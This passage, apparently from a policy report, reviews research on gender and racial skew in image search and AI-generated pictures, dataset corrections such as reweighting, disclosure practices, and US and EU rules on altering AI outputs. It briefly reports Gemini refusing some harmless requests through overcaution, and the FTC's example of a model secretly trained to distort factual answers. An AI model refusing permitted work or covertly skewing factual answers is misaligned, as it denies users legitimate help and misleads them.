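Uncorrected pictures often don't match the statistics. Kay and colleagues compared the share of women in the top 100 Google images for each of 45 occupations with American labour figures. On average, when women made up 50% of an occupation, they made up about 45% of the people in its pictures. Occupations dominated by men seemed to have an even higher share of men in the pictures than in reality, though the statistical evidence for this was modest.

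Counting people also doesn't measure how the pictures present them. Raters thought people who went against an occupation's stereotype looked slightly less professional. Kay and colleagues could not tell whether the raters were biased or the pictures were worse, but they noticed that pictures of female construction workers tended to be sexualised caricatures, a pattern they call the "sexy construction worker problem".

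Metaxa and colleagues examined race as well as gender in *An Image of Society* (2021). People of colour made up only 16% of those shown in search results for an occupation where they were 22% of workers. Women made up 42% of those shown for an occupation where they were 50% of workers, which was little improvement on the earlier study. *Perceptions in Pixels* examined real searches on Google and Bing and found that the results skewed towards lighter skin.

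Pictures sometimes show a more even mix of men and women in a job than the workplace does. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found that image results overrepresented men in most of the jobs it examined. But HR Dive notes that at least 80% of workers were of one sex in 38% of those jobs, while only 21% of the image searches were that one-sided.

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault et al., 2024) examined more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and IMDb, covering 3,495 categories of people such as "nurse" and "banker". Women were underrepresented much more in the images than in online text, public opinion or census data. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied 1.4 million images and videos and found that women looked younger than men, especially in high-status occupations. The American workforce has no such general age gap.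 Search results for chief executives with exactly 27% women could therefore still mislead people if the women looked 30 and the men looked 55.

Image generators can exaggerate gender imbalances in occupations more than search engines do. According to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt was just the occupation's name. Official figures exist for eight of those 11, and women are the majority in seven of the eight.

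If a generator always draws the most common kind of person in a job, it will draw only men for a job that is 60% male. The made-up employer's cutoff had the same effect. This effect is worse for ethnic minorities than for women. Women are the majority in many occupations, so they would still appear in pictures of those jobs, but a group that makes up 10% of the population is the majority in hardly any and would almost disappear.

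Moving exaggerated pictures towards the statistics costs nothing in descriptive accuracy. Skew begins only when a correction goes past the real share.

Such corrections can be patchy. Google said it had fixed its occupation searches, and a University of Washington team led by Yunhe Feng and Chirag Shah later checked ten of them. The results for "CEO" matched labour statistics, but "CEO United States" returned fewer women. The team then tested three ways of reordering the results. For jobs where the results were only slightly off, such as truck driver, only the method that used the labour statistics helped.

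### How much pictures change beliefs

Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people search results with altered proportions of men and women and immediately asked again. The new estimates followed roughly this equation, with all figures in percentage points:

new estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × old estimate + 0.07 × share of women shown

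Switching image results from all men to all women would raise viewers' estimates of women's share of an occupation by about 7 points. If the "CEO" results rose from 11% women to the accurate 27%, estimates would rise by about 1.1 points, and a further rise to 50% would add another 1.6. A single search therefore seems to do little to spread a stereotype or hide an inequality. These figures are uncertain, because the effect of the full switch could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 12 points.

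People in this experiment already knew a lot about the occupations, and their first estimates closely followed the real figures. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) chose occupations that people knew little about. They first ran image searches for "person" in 52 countries, each in the country's main language, and the results showed more men in countries with greater gender inequality. They then showed American participants invented search results for unfamiliar job titles. The Institute for Public Relations reports that the three experiments had 130, 137 and 128 participants.

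Participants who saw mostly men were more likely than those who saw more balanced results to think that men did the job and to choose a man for it. This suggests that pictures matter most when viewers have little other information. Viewers may often have little other information about small ethnic minorities, whom many of them seldom meet, but the experiment tested only gender.

To compare pictures with text, Guilbeault and colleagues had 450 people look up occupations on either Google Images or Google News and then say which gender they associated with each one. Those who used images reported stronger gender associations. The difference also appeared in a rapid word-sorting test, and PetaPixel's *Google Image Search Results are ‘Amplifying Gender Stereotypes’* (2024) reports that it was still there three days later.

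This shows that pictures can leave a longer-lasting impression than a single glance might suggest. It doesn't show that inaccurate pictures do more harm than accurate ones. A news article can describe a banker's work without mentioning the banker's sex, but a photograph nearly always shows it, so even a perfectly representative set of pictures might strengthen an association more than text does.

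In the 2025 study, 459 people took part in a similar experiment. Searching for pictures of occupations strengthened their biases about age and gender, including their hiring preferences. In the same study, ChatGPT wrote résumés that portrayed women as younger and less experienced, and it rated older male applicants more highly.

### Film posters, luxury watches and race

The most detailed experiments on race are by AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*. In one, about 600 Americans saw eight film posters with only white actors, eight with a racially diverse cast, or no posters. They then guessed what percentage of each group's employees "play a leading role in their organization". The average answers were:

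| Group | White-only posters | No posters | Diverse posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66.4% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| Black | 20.3% | 25.0% | 29.1% |
| Asian | 19.5% | 29.1% | 28.5% |
| Latino | 15.8% | 18.7% | 23.0% |

White-only posters widened the perceived gap between white and Black employees from about 35 points to 46, and diverse posters narrowed it to about 31. Seeing eight posters can evidently change what people believe about race and power, at least for a few minutes.

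It is much harder to say which viewers ended up closer to the truth. Read literally, the question is what share of white employees are leaders, and 60% is far too high. Many participants were probably guessing what share of leaders are white, but then the answers for the four groups should total no more than 100%, and without posters they total 133%. AlDahoul and colleagues don't compare the answers with real figures, and the question's wording makes it unclear which figures they could have used.

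Another of their experiments used advertisements for luxury watches. Participants guessed what share of households in each group earned more than $500,000 a year. The researchers set that threshold slightly above the median income of the richest 2%, so the true share for all households is about 1%. People who saw no advertisements guessed 22.7% for white households and 10.9% for Black ones. Those who saw advertisements with diverse models guessed 23.5% and 13.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

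Seeing Black people with expensive watches did not clearly make viewers think that more Black households were rich, which is some evidence against the fear that corrected pictures hide inequality. White-only advertisements lowered viewers' guesses of how many households were rich in every group, including white households, which is hard to explain if people apply what they see to the group in the picture. People who overestimate the number of rich households at least tenfold already have a false idea of wealth, whatever the advertisements show.

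A third experiment tested how *Vogue* covers affect people's estimates of the share of Americans who associate each group with words such as "beautiful" and "classy". It therefore measured beliefs about other people's tastes, not the participants' own. Compared with seeing no covers, seeing diverse covers raised the average estimate for Asian people from 39.9% to 48.8% and for white people from 55.7% to 63.9%, so the gap between them stayed at about 15 points. The gap between Black and white people grew from about 15 points to 20. The covers seem to have made people think that every group was more admired, so the result supports the claim in the paper's title less strongly than it first appears to.

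*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion depicted nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and traditional dress. A count of ethnic groups would not reveal this uniformity. In a survey experiment, diverse generated faces reduced viewers' racial and gender biases, and less diverse ones increased them. Telling viewers that the faces were AI-generated made no difference.

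Viewers' sense of belonging is worth measuring, along with their estimates and prejudices. Metaxa and colleagues also showed people search results with different proportions of women and people of colour and asked whether they would feel they belonged in the occupation. The answers depended on the pictures and on the viewer's race and gender. A picture that overstates the number of Black engineers could mislead a white viewer about engineering and also make a Black student more willing to apply, a benefit that a test of accuracy alone would not measure.

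### Corrections to image generators

A developer can make pictures less representative by accident. Before training DALL-E 2, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data. It reported in *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) that the filter cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. A model trained on the filtered images was more likely to draw men when asked for "a ceo" than one trained on the unfiltered data. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that the filter might be biased.

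OpenAI corrected for the filter's removal of more images of women than of men by weighting the images that remained. If the data had 1,000 captions with the word "woman" and 1,000 with "man", the filter would leave 860 and 940. Giving the women's images a weight of 1/0.86, or about 1.16, and the men's a weight of 1/0.94, or about 1.06, makes each group count as 1,000 again. OpenAI's method applied the same principle to the images themselves, without needing a list of words.

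The reweighting corrected the dataset, but it brought the model back towards the unfiltered data rather than towards equality. If the unfiltered data had shown ten male chief executives for every female one, the corrected data would have too.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of multi-ethnic Nazi soldiers. It also gave similarly unhistorical pictures to a user who asked for a medieval British king, as Silk recounts. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests that clearly should not produce a range. He added that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

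Raghavan described tuning and did not mention any change to the model's original training data. The case is therefore not evidence about dataset correction, although people often cite it in that debate. A 2025 American executive order on AI also used such pictures as an example. Dataset correction could cause similar errors if a developer swapped ethnic terms in the captions of historical photographs without checking them, just as Qian and colleagues' program turned Queen Victoria into a king.

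Wan and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They tested DALL-E 3 on 756 fact-checked cases about the sex and race of people in history, with and without instructions to be diverse. With the instructions, the pictures showed more groups but were less historically accurate. The researchers then had a language model recall or look up who had taken part in the events, and added those facts to the request. This made the pictures much more accurate while keeping them diverse.

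Their remedy suggests that generators can produce varied pictures without losing accuracy. A fair test of a generator would include both requests that leave a person's ethnicity open and requests that determine it, much like Wang, Phan and colleagues' test of language models.

Generators have improved greatly since 2024, but the Midjourney result from 2026 shows that a current one can still produce stereotyped pictures when the request doesn't specify what people should look like. That result concerns present-day occupations, so it doesn't show how well current generators draw historical figures.

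### What the public wants

For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024, shortly after the Gemini affair. Respondents rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
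| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against dangerous or illegal content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| An aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

People in both countries cared more about reducing bias than about an idealised picture of society, though the average rating for the idealised picture was above the midpoint of 4. Women, people who used AI more, and supporters of the Democratic Party or the German Greens tended to rate both goals higher.

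The survey doesn't show what people would choose when these aims conflict, because respondents could give every feature a 7. Its questions were also about AI services in general, and someone who wants accurate medical answers might still like varied pictures of doctors. To learn what people want from a search for "CEO", a researcher would have to show them results with 11%, 27% and 50% women, state the real share, and ask which set the search engine should use.

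People's choices can also differ from what they say they want. Kay and colleagues asked participants to pick one picture for a business presentation and to rate the set it came from. Participants were more likely to pick someone of the sex that dominates the occupation, and they gave higher ratings to sets that fitted the stereotype. A company that ranks pictures by what users select could therefore strengthen a stereotype even if most of its users support reducing bias.

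*Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five experiments with 2,994 American adults on the same problem. People made fewer biased choices when fewer of the AI-generated pictures they were offered were stereotyped. Making people aware of the stereotypes was not enough to stop them from choosing stereotyped pictures that seemed harmless. These results favour changing which pictures are offered over relying on users to correct for stereotypes.

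### Whether corrected pictures hide real inequality

None of these experiments directly tested whether corrected pictures lead viewers to underestimate a real inequality. The film poster experiment came closest, since the diverse posters made people think that more Black and Latino employees were leaders. But it had no true figure for comparison, so there is no way to tell from it whether the estimates became more or less accurate.

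To test this directly, a researcher would ask people about something with a known answer, such as the share of American physicians who are Black. The researcher would first randomly assign them to see uncorrected pictures from a generator, pictures that match the real share, pictures that exceed it, or unrelated pictures, such as landscapes. Unrelated pictures are a better comparison than no pictures because the *Vogue* covers raised the estimates for white people whether or not the models were diverse.

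Participants would then estimate the real share of doctors who are Black, and say how much discrimination they think Black applicants to medical school face and whether they support measures against it. Silk's concern is about the last two answers. Someone might overestimate the number of Black doctors and still know that discrimination exists. The researcher should also measure prejudice, for example by having participants choose between doctors with similar qualifications, because the same pictures might make people both less informed and less prejudiced.

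Small studies would probably miss the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a researcher needs roughly

people per group = 16 × (spread of the estimates / difference)²

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points. By Kay and colleagues' equation, raising the share shown from 27% to 50% changes estimates by 1.6 points, so the test would need 2,500 people per group. AlDahoul and colleagues had about 200. They did find a larger effect on gender in one experiment, where bank advertisements with equal numbers of men and women lowered estimates of men's share of bank employees from 65.9% to 61.1%, compared with seeing none. A difference of that size would need only about 280 people per group.

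People see pictures for years, so the researcher should also show participants the pictures repeatedly over several weeks and question them again later. Another group of participants could see the corrected pictures with a one-sentence caption giving the real share, to test whether the caption prevents a false impression.

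## When a correction must be disclosed

A caption that gives the real share of doctors who are Black is a small disclosure that lets viewers see how far a corrected picture differs from reality, without changing the picture. Developers can make similar disclosures for a hiring tool or a language model by adding a line next to a score or attaching a document to the data.

How much an organization needs to disclose about a correction depends mainly on whether anyone could mistake the corrected output for a measurement. For the hospital model that only staff use to allocate follow-up care, an internal note is enough. A company that releases a corrected language model to the public can't know what people will use it for, but it should expect some of them to ask the model how common something is and believe the answer.

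### Who needs to know

The made-up employer hired 60% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants, and its corrected model scores both groups at 40%. People could misunderstand those scores in different ways.

| Who | Possible mistake | What to tell them | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | The company has always hired both groups alike | The developer evened out a past gap, and how large it was | Next to the scores |
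| Applicant | A person made the decision, or the model copies past decisions | A model scored the application, and how to challenge the result | In the decision letter |
| Auditor | The company used to hire 40% of each group | The original counts and the exact correction | In the model's documentation |
| Outside developer | The model can forecast this employer's decisions | Which uses the correction rules out | In the files that come with the model |

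A notice should give the actual figures wherever they exist. An auditor can't learn the size or direction of the skew from a statement like "This tool promotes fairness." General labels may not help ordinary viewers much either. In AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki's experiment, telling people that faces were AI-generated did not change how the faces affected them.

A correction to a language model alters too many associations to list, but the developer can still describe how the correction was made and report how it affected each group. The developers of C4 could have measured how much minority writing their list of banned words removed and published the result. People learned this only because Dodge and colleagues later investigated.

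### Documentation that travels with the data

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for such information in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A dataset's makers answer questions about why they made it, whom it describes, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it should not be used for. They also state whether they saved the raw data as well as the processed version. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for finished models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card describes a model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups.

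Both documents can get separated from what they describe, for example when someone copies a table without its datasheet. It is safer to record the correction in the data as well, so that anyone who copies the whole file also gets its history. A relabelled hiring file can have one column for what the employer decided and another for the label used in training. A file of swapped sentences can mark each copy and identify the sentence it came from.

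### Keeping an uncorrected copy

Someone may need to study the old pattern or reverse a correction that turns out to be wrong. The kind of correction determines what the developer has to keep to make this possible.

| Correction | What someone needs to undo it |
|---|---|
| Reweighing | The weights |
| Relabelling | A list of the changed records |
| Adding swapped copies | A mark on each added sentence |
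| Rewriting passages | The original passages |
| Removing text | The removed text |

Reweighing is the easiest correction to undo. The employer's hired minority applicants count as 20 people in the weighted file, and each has a weight of 2, so the actual number is 20 / 2 = 10. The same division recovers the other three counts.

A developer can't always keep everything. Hiring files contain personal information that the employer may eventually have to delete, and removed text may include abuse that nobody should republish. The four counts in the hiring example (30, 20, 10 and 40) don't identify anyone and still show the 40-point gap, but an investigator would need the applications themselves to check whether the rejected applicants were qualified. For abusive text, a reasonable compromise is to store it and give access only to approved researchers.

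To get an uncorrected large language model for comparison, a developer who has kept the original data would still have to train a second model on it, which could cost as much as training the first. The developer could instead train two small models, one on the original data and one on the corrected data, and publish the differences. Qian and colleagues' comparison shows that this is possible, although results from small models may not hold for large ones.

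### Invented people and diversity-washing

Some corrections add data about people who don't exist. In *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024), Cedric Whitney and Justin Norman warn that synthetic data can create false confidence in a dataset's diversity, which they call *diversity-washing*. In one case they examine, developers generated synthetic faces to evaluate facial recognition. The dataset looked more diverse, but nobody had photographed more people from the missing groups.

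The hiring example shows how invented data can hide real exclusion. If a developer adds 50 fictional minority applicants and labels them all as hired, the file contains 100 minority applicants, 60 of them labeled as hired, and both groups have a hiring rate of 60%. The company could describe this as a diverse dataset with equal outcomes, although the employer hired only ten real minority applicants.

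Synthetic data are especially misleading in a test. Suppose a company tests a facial recognition system on 100 real minority faces and 900 synthetic ones. The system gets 20 of the real faces and 18 of the synthetic ones wrong, so its overall error rate is 3.8%, but its error rate on real faces is 20%. Synthetic faces may be easier because a generator that has seen few members of a group can't supply the variety missing from its training data.

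Whitney and Norman also worry about consent. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models built on data they obtained improperly. Synthetic data make such rules harder to apply, because a model trained on invented faces is linked only indirectly to the people whose photographs trained the generator.

The objection applies when a company uses invented data as evidence that it has included a group. To guard against this, the company can mark every synthetic example, publish the number of real people from each group, and report test results for real people separately. The objection doesn't apply to a developer who swaps "Black" for "Asian" in a sentence to weaken a stereotype, because the developer isn't claiming to have heard from more Asian people.

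### A sample disclosure

A disclosure for the employer's reweighed hiring model might read as follows. It assumes that the developer has measured the finished model's scores, since balanced data don't guarantee balanced predictions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training data | The employer's decisions on 100 real applicants, 50 from the majority and 50 from the minority. No synthetic applicants. |
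| What the records show | The employer hired 30 majority applicants (60%) and 10 minority applicants (20%). |
| Correction | The developer reweighed the records so that both groups have a hiring rate of 40%. Weights: majority hired 0.67, majority rejected 1.5, minority hired 2, minority rejected 0.75. The developer changed no outcomes and deleted no records. |
| Reason | The developer believes both groups should have the same hiring rate. |
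| What nobody has checked | Whether the employer's decisions reflected the applicants' ability to do the job. |
| Effect | Average scores are 0.4 for both groups. Without the correction they are 0.6 and 0.2. |
| Unsuitable uses | Estimating past hiring rates, forecasting this employer's decisions, or investigating it for discrimination. |
| Original records | The employer keeps them, and investigators can request access. |
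| Notice beside each score | "The developer adjusted these scores to remove a past gap. This company hired 60% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants." |

The reason and the unchecked assumption belong in separate rows because people can accept one and dispute the other. Someone might share the developer's moral view and still want to give the rejected applicants a skills test.

Companies have a motive to leave the weights out of what they disclose. In the United States, a court might treat the weights as evidence that the company handled people's records differently because of their ethnicity, the legal risk Xiang describes. Disclosure will probably be rare unless the law rewards it or penalizes companies that don't disclose.

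### The American proposal on hidden steering

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published in the Federal Register on July 7, 2026, proposed to treat some undisclosed changes as deception. It applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

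Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the FTC's reasoning:

1. AI companies advertise their systems as giving the best answer that the technology allows.
2. Consumers therefore expect accurate answers that serve their own goals, and they seldom check them.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards a different goal breaks that promise.
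4. This is likely to be deception whatever the company's motive, even if it was trying to comply with a state law.

The FTC's best-known example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, quotes the FTC's imagined motive, which is to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary mistakes caused by a system's technical limits would not count, nor would blocking illegal content or writing fiction at a user's request.

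Disclosure can cure the deception, but the FTC would require a more prominent notice the further a system departs from what users expect. Spencer Fane's lawyers explain that neither a line in the terms of service nor a notice that appears once in small print would be enough.

Whether this covers the employer's corrected model depends on how the developer sells it. If a user asks what share of minority applicants the company hired, and the model outputs 40% when the true figure is 20%, that is close to the FTC's example. If the developer sells the model as a forecast of the employer's decisions, the correction also makes it worse at what the buyer paid for. But if the developer promises that the model finds people who can do the job, and the employer had rejected qualified minority applicants, the correction may bring the scores closer to what the buyer wanted. The FTC's argument is strongest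 for corrections of historical bias, where the original data are accurate, and weak for corrections of label bias.

*FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), an article in the digital marketing trade publication PPC Land, notes that the FTC's proposal doesn't define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins. Nearly every assistant goes through post-training that changes its answers, so this ambiguity could affect almost any company.

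The FTC accepted comments until July 31. The Federal Register still listed the policy statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and there is no sign of a final version since. Even a final statement would only announce how the FTC reads existing law. Lawyers at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner call a policy statement the FTC's least binding tool.

### Two executive orders and a Colorado law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025, after the dispute over Gemini's pictures. The order covers models the federal government buys and lists ideas the administration objects to, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A vendor can meet one of the order's requirements by disclosing its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything.

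Executive Order 14365 followed in December 2025. It required the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", which led to the FTC's proposal. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that appears to force companies to alter outputs for ideological reasons.

The original Colorado law, passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. PPC Land reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law was unconstitutional. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by forcing developers to discriminate. This argument resembles the anticlassification doctrine, since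 a developer might have to treat people differently by race to equalise their results. Three days later, a federal court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law.

In May, before any court had decided whether the law was constitutional, Colorado's legislature voted to repeal and replace it. The new version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives people rights and information when companies use automated systems to make decisions about them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A news report cited by civil rights groups describes the change as replacing the duty to prevent discrimination with disclosure. The FTC thinks the new version still raises many of the same concerns. According to Spencer Fane's lawyers, the FTC objects that developers could be liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products.

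The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive consumers would conflict with Section 5 and give way to it. No court has ruled on this theory, and the FTC's own remedy, a prominent notice, weakens it. If the notice cures the deception, a company can adjust its model to comply with Colorado's law and satisfy Section 5 by telling its users. The FTC would have to show that the state law forbids such a notice or obstructs federal law in some other way.

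### Does correction make a model less accurate?

In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), nine civil rights organisations argue that bias itself causes inaccurate outputs, and they reject the assumption that reducing bias means suppressing accuracy. Their example is a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects Black applicants in similar circumstances. They say that under the FTC's theory, a company might be deceiving people by correcting such a system. They also point out that the FTC cites no consumer whom a company misled by complying with civil rights laws or state rules on AI.

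They are right about the tenants if the system is meant to predict who will pay the rent. The hospital program is a similar case. But their argument doesn't cover a model that gives the made-up employer's past hiring rate as 40% for both groups. The FTC could have avoided much of this dispute by saying it objected only to false answers about facts.

*AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), separates speech from conduct. A chatbot's answer about history is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government control. Rejecting a tenant or a job applicant is conduct, and the government can forbid discrimination there without forcing anyone to state a falsehood. A California court has let a man who was rejected for more than 100 jobs pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened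 the applications. The ACLU adds that reasonable consumers expect products to comply with discrimination laws, so a company doesn't mislead them by following those laws.

This matches the earlier distinction between a model that describes a biased bank and one that makes lending decisions for it. Models that do both are the difficult cases. A recruiter might use the employer's corrected scores to choose applicants and then quote those scores in a report on the company's hiring record. Obeying discrimination law would justify the first use, but the recruiter would still need to know about the skew before writing the report.

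### Who decides what is accurate

Digital rights groups object to the FTC's role more than to disclosure itself. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The EFF and two other groups filed a longer argument, the *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). The groups ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a prominent warning that they put ideology before accuracy. They also warn that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

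The three groups add that no model has a neutral original state to return to, because developers make choices at every stage, from selecting text to deciding which answers to reward. Rogers makes the same point about data. This is a good objection to a general accuracy standard for chatbots, but developers can still disclose a dataset correction by comparing the data before and after the change, without claiming that the earlier version was neutral.

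Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF distinguish two kinds of compulsory disclosure. The government can sometimes require a company to publish uncontroversial facts about a product, such as where its training data came from. Making a company declare that it has subordinated accuracy to an ideology is much harder to defend, because the company may not believe it. In the sample disclosure, the hiring rates and weights are uncontroversial facts. The developer's reason is a moral view, and a law requiring its disclosure might be harder to defend.

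The groups suggest requiring companies to publish model cards or system prompts instead. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts, and an analysis of 32,000 model cards that found them unevenly informative. Publishing the system prompt would reveal any instruction to vary the ethnicity of people in pictures, but not a correction to the dataset, because reweighed records and deleted pages leave no trace in the prompt. A model card would need a section on changes to the training data to disclose such a correction.

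Opposition also came from groups that share the FTC's dislike of state regulation. *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, agrees that different rules in every state would burden companies, since they can't build 50 versions of a chatbot. R Street wants Congress to set a national framework and opposes using Section 5 for "algorithmic speech-policing". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks state AI laws raise free-speech problems but urges restraint from the FTC. R Street's position is more consistent than the FTC's for anyone who objects to states influencing what models say, because a federal agency that judged the models' accuracy would influence it too.

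In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group, disagrees with R Street about state AI legislation. It argues that most state AI bills are narrow and that more than 80% of those introduced in 2025 and 2026 did not pass. It agrees that only Congress can displace state laws in this way.

Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees with the FTC's starting point that AI products are not exempt from the law on deception. The FTC has already acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. It could bring the same kind of case against a developer that advertised a corrected hiring model as an exact forecast of an employer's decisions. The agency would only have to compare that claim with the product, without ruling on historical injustice.

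### What the European Union requires

The American proposal warns companies about hidden corrections, while Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias and deal with it. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit systems, so a developer's deadline depends on that amendment.

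Article 10 contains both standards that Deery and Bailey describe. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for their intended purpose. This requirement favours descriptive accuracy. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. According to the Act's preamble, historical data can contain such biases.

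The two duties can conflict over historical bias. The employer's file is a complete and correct record of its decisions, but a developer who trains a hiring tool on it would have to address the 40-point gap if the gap could lead to illegal discrimination. Article 10 doesn't specify reweighing or any other method. The words "for their intended purpose" reduce the conflict a little, since a file that accurately records whom an employer hired may still be unsuitable for deciding whom it should hire.

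The Act also requires documentation, but most of it is for regulators and business customers. Developers must record where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it, and authorities can ask to see these records. Employers must tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but not that the developer corrected the data. An applicant in Paris might therefore learn that a model scored her without learning that the original data showed discrimination.

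Article 10 also affects how developers find out whether a correction is needed. To check for ethnic bias, they usually need to know people's ethnicity, which European law treats as sensitive. The Act lets them use this information only under strict conditions, one of which is that they could not detect the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic data. This protects privacy but encourages developers to try synthetic data first, and Whitney and Norman's warning applies directly to that practice. A developer who tests a hiring tool on fictional minority applicants may find no bias because they lack whatever led the employer to reject the real ones, such as a degree from a college the employer's assessors distrusted.
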